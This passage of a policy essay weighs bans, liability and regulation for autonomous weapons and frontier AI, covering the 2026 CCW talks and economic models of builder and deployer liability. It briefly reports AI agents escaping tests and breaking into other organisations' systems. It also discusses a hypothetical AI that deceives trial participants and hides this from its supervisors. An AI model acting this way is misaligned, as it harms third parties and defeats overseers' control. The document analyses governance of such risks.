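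A treaty's ban leads to criminal punishment only if a government is willing to enforce it. A state that secretly builds germ weapons will not prosecute its own scientists. Until 2004, a state that had never joined the conventions had no general duty to make the banned acts crimes. That year the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to forbid private groups to make, acquire, possess or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution does not cover drone swarms, so a government that hosted the firm in the invented case would have to decide for itself whether to make the sale a crime.

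### Binding the stage with the fewest actors

The history of chemical and biological weapons suggests a general argument for binding builders. Governments can monitor only a limited number of people, so a ban should bind the stage that the fewest people can carry out and that is hardest to hide. Stopping that stage also prevents the later ones. For many weapons, that stage is production, because a few large factories can supply thousands of users.

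The argument does not always favour a ban on production. For nuclear weapons in space, it favours a ban on deployment, because few countries can launch anything into orbit and every launch is visible from far away, whereas a warhead can sit unseen in a bunker. Because the argument is about enforcement rather than blame, governments that follow it could also end up inspecting a blameless factory and ignoring the people most eager to misuse its products.

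Nuclear material is the best suited to a ban on production. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members from making nuclear weapons and requires them to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, and enriching that much takes an industrial plant with many centrifuges. Inspectors can weigh the uranium and count the centrifuges. The system has failed at times. Iraq hid an enrichment programme from inspectors in the 1980s, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

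Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, thinks that the small number of nuclear-armed states depends both on this verification system and on other states' decisions not to build the bomb. He also describes the bargain behind the system. In 1946, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed giving one international body exclusive control of atomic power, from raw materials to power stations, but the Soviet Union refused. President Eisenhower suggested in 1953 that countries share peaceful nuclear technology and renounce the weapons in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of that idea. Inspections of builders therefore worked partly because builders who accepted them received peaceful nuclear technology they wanted.

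A ban on production would be hard to enforce for small drones. People assemble them from motors, cameras and circuit boards that hobbyists also buy, and Ukraine alone made more than a million in 2024. Inspecting every workshop would still reveal little, because software may be the only difference between a drone steered by a pilot and one that picks its own targets. A ban on use would also be hard to enforce. Attacks are highly visible, but Anews reports that public information often does not establish how far humans were involved in them. Investigators may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone approved a strike. For swarms, the most promising point of control may be the few firms that can make hundreds of drones work together, as long as they remain few.

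For AI models, the enforcement argument supports binding builders before a firm publishes a model's weights, but it is little help afterwards, when there are too many possible deployers to watch. Only a few firms can afford to train the most capable models, and legislators can identify them by the computing power they use. Their data centres are too big to hide, although outsiders cannot see what the computers inside are doing.

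Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to enforce prohibitions on weaponised and uncontainable AI. He acknowledges that even a widely accepted rule is hard to monitor, because AI researchers work for competing companies in many countries. When biologists agreed on limits to gene-splicing at Asilomar, California, in 1975, almost all of them worked for public institutions, and most of the world's leading researchers could meet in one place. An agency for AI would also have nothing as easy to measure as uranium. It could perhaps count specialised chips, but chips have far more peaceful uses than highly enriched uranium does.

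### The expert group's text of September 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted "elements of an instrument", a set of paragraphs that could become a treaty or remain a political statement. The group adopted them on 4 September 2026.

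The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft that the expert group produced in December, covers production as well as use. It prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. Under a further clause, states are to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures. Under another, these rules must be taken into account in "design, development, and use".

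The adopted elements are much closer to rules about use alone. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped the references to design and development after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. It also dropped the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, which builders would have had to meet. Human Rights Watch reports that restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law survived, but does not mention whether the clause on manufacturing and stockpiling did. Even if it did, its ban on manufacturing would cover only weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully, and few governments would admit to making those.

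The text still deals with builders to some extent. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a later meeting that it contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic and unofficial transcript. The elements also refer to legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful. Many states already have this duty under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and it begins while the weapon is still being studied or developed. Such a review may lead an army to cancel a contract, but it does not give anyone outside the army a say.

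Another automatic United Nations transcript records Türkiye's delegate saying that nothing in the report should affect research, development or industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data. She added that the report creates no new legal obligations. The United Nations transcript shows that Panama agreed on this last point, but regretted the gaps in the text and wanted a binding treaty.

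The chair also settled the definition of an autonomous weapon, recording that it depends on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected a definition based on what the system was designed for. Defining these weapons by capability is nearly the opposite of the laser protocol's approach, and it makes evasion harder, because a state cannot escape the definition by saying it designed a weapon to work under human control. But the definition suits a ban on use better than a ban on production. Some navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically when there is no time for a human to react. A ban on building every weapon with such a capability would take those guns away, whereas a ban on certain uses could let navies keep them.

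The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as a guardian of the law of war, suggested a narrower ban on building. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to forbid anyone to "develop and use" autonomous weapons that target people. The proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording close to the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of a mine. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects that once such weapons exist, police forces will want them and armed groups will obtain them.

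For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would restrict use rather than development. It would let armies aim them only at things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These remain military, whereas a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. This combination of bans on development and limits on use seems better than either a general ban on building or a ban on use alone. It forbids development where the machine has the worst uses and the fewest good ones, and it would still allow the naval guns. The expert group had not accepted the proposal when it finished its draft, and in November the ICRC was still asking for a ban on weapons that target people.

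### The Review Conference of November 2026

Member states took up the elements at a Review Conference in Geneva that began on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Before it started, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on new rules. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that this effort failed. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

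The choice of verb was deliberate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. It could still recommend a binding protocol, but a single government could then block it under the consensus rule.

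Russia has stated its objections most plainly. In September, its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions in advance. He thought such weapons could reduce harm in war, and he wanted each state to decide how humans should control them. On this view, a state could build whatever it liked and would answer only for breaking the law in battle.

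The American delegate spoke more warmly of the expert group's work. She praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, and asked for several more years to clarify how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. She did not rule out an instrument in that speech, but Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia both opposed a binding one in November. She also suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law. Outsiders would then learn only what each army chose to disclose about its use of autonomous weapons.

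The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate at once. According to Anews, it called for a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and would restrict the development and use of the rest. It pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had called for a faster process, with a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others. It counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference and called the result a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament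 chief, was more hopeful and said a binding treaty was still possible.

Supporters of a treaty could follow the example of the Mine Ban Treaty and negotiate elsewhere, probably in the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. There they could ban development as well as use. South Africa and India both warned in September against moving the talks, and India also wanted any rules not to restrict legitimate research. A treaty made without the main producers would mostly bind countries that were not going to build these weapons. It could still affect the firm in the invented case if the country that hosts its factory joined and made selling swarms to militias a crime.

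## What happens when deployers cannot pay for the harm

Where no treaty or criminal law forbids a sale, the fear of paying damages may still make builders and deployers more careful, but only if they have something to lose. The militia in the invented drone swarm case may own little besides its weapons, in which case a court order to compensate seventy victims would hardly trouble it. Economists have worked out how much this weakens liability and when making the builder pay can help.

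In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Shavell (2008) concludes that the case for lawsuits must rest largely on the incentive they create to reduce risk, because insurance compensates people more cheaply. He cites estimates that legal and related costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives through the courts.

### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider, and it need not be the party at fault. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* gives the example of a factory whose pollution bothers a household. If the cheapest solution is for the household to move, the household is the cheapest cost avoider.

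Calabresi and Hirschoff later turned the idea into a test for strict liability. A court deciding a negligence case compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Under their test, the court asks only which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it.

For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends on the precaution. A captain can easily find out whether there is a school near the fuel depot, and the firm can easily fit a remote shut-off, which the captain probably couldn't add. So the principle supports giving each of them some duties. It also assumes that whoever must pay for the harm can afford to.

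### Injurers who lose everything either way

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident exactly like one that causes $30,000 of harm, because they would lose everything in both cases.

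Someone who cannot pay in full for the harm he might cause is likely to take too little care, and may take up a risky activity that he would avoid if he had to pay in full. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, and spends too little on safety. Such injurers also have less reason to buy insurance. If a man with $30,000 insured himself against a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses that he would never otherwise have to pay.

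The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a $20,000 safety feature cuts the chance of a $1 million harm from 10% to 5%. The feature reduces the expected harm from $100,000 to $50,000, so it is worth its cost. Under strict liability, if an injurer can't pay in full, fitting the feature cuts his expected payment by only 5% of his assets, so he will fit it only if he has more than $400,000. Under negligence, fitting it frees him from liability and cuts his expected payment by 10% of his assets, so he will fit it if he has more than $200,000. Someone with $100,000 won't fit it under either rule.

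A drawback of negligence is that an injurer who has taken proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he has too little reason to limit how often he takes the risk. An army that tested its swarm properly might still launch it too often.

A wealthy deployer who is hard to find poses a similar problem. Shavell proposes raising the damages. If injurers have to pay in only one case in four, a court can restore the right incentive by awarding four times the harm. But this can't work on a militia with no money, because it couldn't pay even the original damages.

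### Making the builder pay the rest

The law can instead extend liability to somebody who has money and some influence over the risk, as it does when it makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked when a product's maker should pay for harm its customers do to third parties. They considered both accidents, such as a lawnmower flinging a stone into a neighbour's eye, and deliberate gun crimes.

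In their model, many manufacturers compete for customers, and all can afford to pay for any harm. Buyers can see how safe each product is, though buyers of AI models often cannot. The manufacturer spends *x* on the safety of each unit, the user's own care costs *y*, and the unit causes harm *d* with probability *p*, which falls as *x* or *y* rises. Leaving other production costs aside, each unit costs society *x* + *y* + *pd*.

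A user who can pay for the harm bears this whole cost: *x* in the price, *y* in effort and *pd* in expected damages. He therefore has good reason to be careful, to buy no more units than are worth having, and to pay extra for any safety feature that saves more than it costs. Competition leads manufacturers to supply what he wants. Hay and Spier conclude that the user alone should be liable in this case.

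If the user's assets, *w*, are smaller than the harm, he bears only *x* + *y* + *pw*. He therefore takes too little care, buys too much and prefers a cheap, dangerous product, which manufacturers will sell him. Hay and Spier propose residual-manufacturer liability, under which the user pays first, up to *w*, and the manufacturer pays the remaining *d* − *w*. The manufacturer adds its expected share, *p*(*d* − *w*), to the price, so the user again faces the full cost when he decides whether to buy. The manufacturer also has a reason to make the product safer.

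The user is still too careless, because he can lose only *w*. But he would be even more careless if the manufacturer paid for everything, so Hay and Spier make him pay first. They show that no other way of dividing strict liability does better if users have the same wealth and tend to cause the same amount of harm.

The earlier example of the safety feature shows how the rule works when a deployer causes the harm and only the builder can fit the feature. The harm in the fourth row is much larger.

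| Harm | Who pays | Fall in deployer's expected payment | Fall in builder's expected payment | Cost of the feature | Does the builder fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Deployer, in full | 50 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 1,000 | Deployer with assets of 100 | 5 | 0 | 20 | No |
| 1,000 | The same deployer, and the builder owes the other 900 | 5 | 45 | 20 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | The same deployer, and a builder with assets of 10,000 owes the rest | 5 | 500 | 20,000 | No |

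In the second row, the deployer would pay at most 5 extra for the feature, so no builder could sell it to him for 20. In the third row, the feature saves the builder 45 and the deployer 5, which together equal the 50 it is worth to society. The builder fits it even though the deployer is no richer.

Without a rule of this kind, the market would do little to protect the town. A company that injures its own customers may lose sales, but Polinsky and Shavell point out in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that market forces don't penalise a company for harming strangers. The townspeople were not potential buyers of a drone swarm, so they could not punish the firm by taking their business elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical of manufacturers' liability to customers for many widely sold products, but they think the case for liability to strangers is stronger.

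### When some buyers are more dangerous than others

Residual-manufacturer liability can backfire when safe and dangerous users buy the same product. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99% are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. None of them could pay any damages.

If the manufacturer isn't liable, the price is $10 and everybody buys. This is the best result for society, because even the dangerous buyers value the product at one cent more than the $310 cost of making it and bearing the harm. If the manufacturer is liable, it must add the average harm of $3 to the price. At $13, the product costs a cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they all leave. The only customers left are the dangerous ones the rule was meant to discourage, and the manufacturer has to charge them $310,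 which they are willing to pay.

Residual-manufacturer liability works better than making users alone liable if dangerous buyers are the first to stop buying when the price rises. For machines that can kill on a large scale, they may well be the ones who keep buying. A militia planning an attack might pay almost anything for a swarm, whereas a rescue service has a fixed budget.

Another distortion arises when some users can pay for the harm they cause, others can't, and the manufacturer can't tell them apart. A solvent user who bought the ordinary product would pay for other people's accidents through its price, and pay again if he caused one himself. Manufacturers attract such users with a product so safe that only people worried about damages would choose it. Hay and Spier find that these users end up with more safety than is worth paying for, and prefer user-only liability if most users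 are solvent and residual-manufacturer liability if enough of them are not.

Both distortions arise because the manufacturer can't distinguish between its customers. A firm that sells a few swarms a year can investigate each buyer, and the builder of a closed AI model can cut off a customer. Residual liability works well for these builders because it gives them a reason to use that control. A builder that gives away a model's weights can't investigate or cut off its users, and it charges no price that could include the expected damages. Making it liable for everyone's misuse might stop it from publishing, which would protect the town but also keep the model from the researchers and volunteers whom Jeremy Howard wants to protect.

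Hay and Spier also ask where the chain of liability should end. In 1995, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made of fertiliser and diesel fuel, which he carried in a rented lorry. Hay and Spier leave open whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the rental company should all pay. Calabresi's principle suggests that the fertiliser maker is a better candidate for liability than the rental company, because it might be able to make its product harder to detonate, while the rental company could hardly have known what McVeigh would put in the lorry. By the same reasoning, the firm that enables two hundred drones to attack together is a better candidate than the company that sold it the motors.

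### A harm larger than everyone's assets

Residual-manufacturer liability works in Hay and Spier's model because the manufacturer can always pay, but in the last row of the table it can't. The harm is now 1,000,000 (in thousands of dollars, so $1 billion), which is the damage threshold in California's law. The safety feature still costs 20,000 and cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 5%, so it reduces the expected harm by 50,000. But the builder and the deployer have only 10,100 between them, so fitting the feature reduces their expected payments by only 5% of that, or 505.

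Dividing the liability differently between the builder and the deployer doesn't change this, because together they can't lose more than they have. Under negligence, the feature would free them from liability altogether, but that would save them at most 1,010. Punitive damages for the disaster would add nothing, because ordinary damages would already take everything they have. Under strict liability, they would need more than 400,000 between them before the feature was worth its cost.

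Deployers would have no financial reason to limit a disaster once it was large enough to ruin them. The law professor Gabriel Weil, writing in Noema, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts the company that created it. The company's finances would be no worse if the system killed another million people.

Large companies can pay more than the builder in the table, but they can also put dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell thinks extending liability to the parent reduces risk if the parent has its own assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. This helps only up to the value of the parent's assets.

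A legislature that wants the feature on every machine therefore has to require it before anyone is hurt. The builder in the table has only 10,000 in assets, so the requirement will stop it from building the machine unless an investor or a customer pays for the feature. That may be the right outcome, because even with the feature, each machine costs society 70,000 in safety spending and expected harm, and nobody should build one that brings less benefit than that.

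A ban on deployment may still deter deployers who cannot pay damages, because prison can deter people who have no money. Shavell recommends considering criminal penalties for that reason, although he notes that they are costly to impose. A penniless commander who expects to be caught has a strong reason not to launch the swarm. Deployers' inability to pay weakens the threat of damages, which is a reason to replace damages with prohibitions and prison sentences. Whether these should bind the deployer or the builder depends on who can take the precaution and whom the authorities can find. Only the firm could have fitted the feature, and the authorities could inspect the firm before it sold anything.

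### Choosing between regulation and liability

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell compares the two approaches on four grounds:

- whether the authorities or the parties themselves know more about the risk;
- whether the parties could pay for the harm;
- whether they might escape being sued;
- how much each approach costs to administer.

A builder understands its own design better than an inspector does, which usually favours liability for advanced machines. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors work all the time. The case for regulation is stronger when a machine could kill hundreds, because firms with few assets could not pay for the harm, but safety rules still work on them. It is also stronger when deployers can hide from a lawsuit, or when builders can escape one because nobody can prove which machine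 did the damage.

The four considerations don't always carry equal weight. If a firm could pay for only 1% of a disaster's damage, liability gives it very little reason to act on its better knowledge. An inspector who knows less but can require a shut-off may then prevent more harm. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that either approach can be better, but that using both is generally an advantage.

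Unlike a ban, safety regulation may still let companies build too many dangerous machines, because a company that obeys every rule doesn't thereby pay for the expected harm that remains. A government could limit the number by requiring minimum assets or compulsory insurance, both of which Shavell (2005) discusses. But an asset requirement can exclude the wrong firms. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected harm of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out careful firms that were willing to pay the $100,000. For machines capable of mass destruction, such a requirement would come close to banning small builders while leaving the largest companies free to build them.

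In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, an "important, albeit subsidiary" role in governing AI. If they had to choose, they would choose regulation, largely because the threat of damages can't give an AI company enough reason to avoid harms larger than it could pay for. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair. A victim may also be unable to show that a particular AI system was involved, and a case can take years.

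Relying only on the fear of lawsuits creates a further problem, even when companies can pay for the harm. The companies that believe their models are safest will push ahead fastest, and some of them will be wrong. A rule that applies to every company doesn't depend on how safe each one believes its models are.

Van der Merwe and colleagues want to keep lawsuits even after regulation exists. Courts can respond to a new danger before a regulator has updated its rules, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company asks its model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought existing law might well make the company liable for negligence. Two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The damage was far smaller than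 in the hypothetical. Lawsuits are best suited to harms of that size because a company can pay for them.

### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies directly to van der Merwe and colleagues. He agrees that ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible. He proposes making the company pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would pay for that harm, plus punitive damages for the risk it took.

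In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive an extra $20 million.

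This is the strongest reply to the argument that liability can't handle very large harms, because a company needs only enough money to pay for the expected harm. Suppose the builder in the last row of the table had assets of 150,000. Under ordinary strict liability, the feature would cost 20,000 and save the builder and deployer only about 7,500, so the builder still wouldn't fit it. But suppose every such machine first does some minor harm, and a court then charges the builder for the expected harm from a catastrophe. The builder would owe 100,000 without the feature and 50,000 with it, so it would save money by fitting the feature, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

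The result depends on how often the machines give a warning. If only one in ten did, the court would have to charge ten times as much to create the same incentive. The builder would then owe 1,000,000 for a near miss by a machine without the feature, which is as much as the catastrophe would cost and far more than the builder has. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if such "warning shots" are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

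American law would also have to change. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times the actual harm. In the clinical trial, the punitive award is two hundred times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts could relax these limits, but that legislatures could do so faster and more clearly.

Juries would find it hard to estimate a 0.2% risk, but regulators also need some estimate to decide how strict to be. Weil argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. He also argues that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas regulators are better at making them adopt methods that already work. The second argument is a serious point in favour of liability for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe.

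A company that expects to pay for near misses could prevent them without reducing the larger danger. For example, it might train its model to avoid small, visible deceptions without making it any more honest when the stakes are high. Weil concedes this problem in the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make damages depend heavily on whether reducing the small harm also tends to reduce the risk of the large one. Courts would find that link much harder to measure than the harm to a hundred patients.

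A company could also hide its near misses. Two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered during tests had not noticed, and might never have known they had a claim if Anthropic had not told them. An award of $2 billion would give a company a strong reason not to disclose such an incident. Weil's proposal would therefore need a legal duty to report these incidents, with penalties for hiding them.

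Weil still relies mainly on liability. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he was to combine punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. But he accepts that other rules must fill some gaps. He thinks a court might hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of a model that Meta had published, but could not plausibly do so if Chinese companies learned from the model, OpenAI rushed to stay ahead of them, and its next system hurt people. He suggests that this gap may warrant some direct regulation of open models.

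Near misses are also unlikely when a machine does what its deployer wants. The militia's commander could test his swarm on an empty field and then attack the town. A court would have no reason to charge the firm before the attack, and afterwards the firm could lose no more than it owned. A law against selling swarms to armed groups could prevent the sale.

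## How each rule changes the builder's investment in safety

A buyer can ask whether a drone has a remote shut-off and test it before paying. Much of the work that makes an AI system safe is harder to see. The builder chooses what to train the system on, how long to test it and which faults to fix, and customers may learn how well it did this only when something goes wrong. Hay and Spier assumed that buyers can tell how safe each product is. Recent theoretical papers on AI examine, with and without that assumption, how much builders will spend on safety when the law puts the burden on them, on their customers or on both. These papers deal with ordinary errors such as a wrong diagnosis, so their results apply only partly to mass destruction.

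### When customers cannot see how safe a system is

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a company that builds an AI system and an expert who uses it, such as a doctor. The doctor is both deployer and operator, because she decides whether to use the system and checks what it produces. Events happen in this order:

1. The builder spends money on making the system more reliable, which nobody outside can observe, and sets a price.
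2. The doctor sees the price, guesses how reliable the system is and decides whether to buy it.
3. The system recommends either a risky treatment, such as surgery, or a safe one.
4. The doctor can pay to check whether the recommendation rests on a hallucination, a confident but false output. A check catches some hallucinations but not all.
5. The doctor chooses a treatment. If a risky treatment harms the patient, the law makes either her or the builder pay.

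If the doctor pays for mistakes, she has the right incentive to check the system's advice. She bears the whole cost of a mistake, so she checks only when checking is worth the effort. If the builder pays, only concern for her patients and her reputation gives her a reason to check, so she will often check too little. She may also be too cautious. If she knows she won't bother to check and fears for her reputation, she may refuse to use a system that would have helped her patients.

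But if the doctor pays for harm, the builder has no reason to improve the system. Suppose doctors believe that a system is 90% reliable and pay accordingly. The builder could cut its safety budget, let reliability slip to 80% and charge the same price, because no doctor could tell. Doctors foresee this, so they pay only for the reliability the technology is already known to have reached, and the builder invests nothing. If the builder has to pay for harm, it has a reason to invest even when customers can't see the improvement.

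The builder then improves the system until the cost of a further unit of reliability equals *qH*/2, where *q* is the chance that the risky treatment would harm the patient and *H* is the size of the harm. The division by two comes from the assumption that an unreliable system still gives the right answer half the time. If the doctor checks and catches a share *m* of hallucinations, the builder's incentive shrinks to (1 − *m*)*qH*/2, so better human supervision can lead the builder to invest less in reliability.

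Which rule is better depends on how reliable the technology already is. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that is worth 4 to the doctor, would harm 30% of patients and does 20 of damage when it harms one. Harming a patient also costs the doctor 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Those figures, together with their formula for the cost of improving the system, give these results:

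| Reliability before the builder invests | Who pays for harm | Final reliability | Does the doctor check? | Chance of harm | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doctor | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Builder | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Doctor | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Builder | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Doctor | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Builder | 98% | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

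Joint profit is what the builder and the doctor earn together after compensating the patient. By that measure, the doctor should pay the compensation until the technology would be about 65% reliable without any investment from the builder, and the builder should pay after that. Once a system is good enough for the doctor to stop checking, making her pay achieves little, but making the builder pay still leads the builder to improve the system.

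However, the rule with the higher joint profit isn't always the safer one. At 80%, patients suffer harm almost three times as often when the builder pays as when the doctor does. Joint profit is higher under that rule mainly because the doctor carries out more successful operations. That may be a fair trade in a hospital, but a legislature trying to prevent a massacre would care much more about the chance of harm. The table also shows that when the doctor pays, improving the technology from 80% to 90% makes harm more common, because she stops checking.

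Making the operator pay for a machine's mistakes can be the better rule only if it is worthwhile for the operator to check the machine's targets. A captain usually can't check a drone swarm's targets in time, which adds an economic reason to hold the firm that built the drones responsible for their mistakes.

The case for making the builder pay is weaker if customers can see how reliable the system is. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the operator pay then leads to the right amount of both checking and investment, because the operator will pay more for a better system. Publishing results from independent tests could therefore give builders some of the incentive that liability would.

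Under a compromise rule, the operator pays unless she checked, in which case the builder pays. This encourages checking, sometimes to excess, because a doctor, for example, may check only to protect herself. Courts must also establish whether she checked and perhaps what she found. When the technology is good enough that she doesn't check, the builder isn't liable and again has no reason to invest in safety.

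All these results assume that there is one builder and that both sides have enough money to pay for any harm. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the best rule would change if either side couldn't pay, and that regulation might be needed before any harm occurs.

### A safety floor that lowers safety

A legislature could instead require a minimum level of safety, and would then have to decide who must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a builder that creates a general-purpose system and brings it to some level of safety. A downstream firm then adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer still. In the model, safer products bring in more revenue, which the two firms divide in proportions they agreed on before either started work.

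Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two firms split equally, and that each firm's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. Each firm earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, whoever added it. It therefore adds 1 unit, because beyond that point more safety would cost it more than 1 per unit. Without regulation, the finished product has a safety level of 2. The table shows what happens when the legislature imposes various floors and the revenue share stays fixed at half.

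| Floor | Builder adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Builder's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 for the downstream firm | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 1.8 for the downstream firm, 1 for the builder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.4 for the downstream firm, 1.2 for the builder | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

The floor of 1.8 makes the product less safe, even though the product was already safer than that. It guarantees the builder a product with a safety level of 1.8 even if the builder does no safety work. The builder's half of the revenue is then 1.8, and it has no costs. If it kept adding 1, it would receive 2 and spend 0.5, leaving it with 1.5. So it stops, and the downstream firm has to do all the safety work. The downstream firm complies because it still makes a small profit.

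In this example, any floor between 1.5 and 2 on the downstream firm alone has the same effect. A floor below 1.5 changes nothing, while one above 2 raises safety, though the builder contributes only enough to stop the downstream firm from giving up. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has a floor that backfires, whatever the fixed revenue share, as long as neither firm takes all the revenue. The range of floors that backfire widens as the builder's share grows. They also find the effect in an example where the firms agree on their shares after learning of the floor.

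Adding a floor of 1 for the builder restores the original level of safety, because the builder can no longer leave all the safety work to its customer. More surprisingly, stricter floors on both firms make both richer, as the last row of the table shows. A unit of safety is worth 2 to the firms together but only 1 to whichever firm adds it, so each does less than they would both like. They could promise each other to do more, but once the builder had done its part, the downstream firm would profit by breaking its promise. A legal floor on both makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

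This objection to binding deployers alone is serious only if the standard is low. Murphy and Woods's first law demands the highest standards of anyone who deploys a robot, so it would probably avoid the problem. A law requiring deployers to do slightly less than they already do could cause the problem, unless it also bound builders, as the EU AI Act does.

The example has no accidents or victims, and safety is profitable because customers want it. If the buyers of a drone swarm don't care about strangers, the builder would already be investing little in safety, so a minimum safety standard for the downstream firm could hardly lead the builder to cut back.

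### Competing downstream firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one builder that supplies its system to several firms competing for the same consumers. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The builder first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the system. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do and how much to sell.

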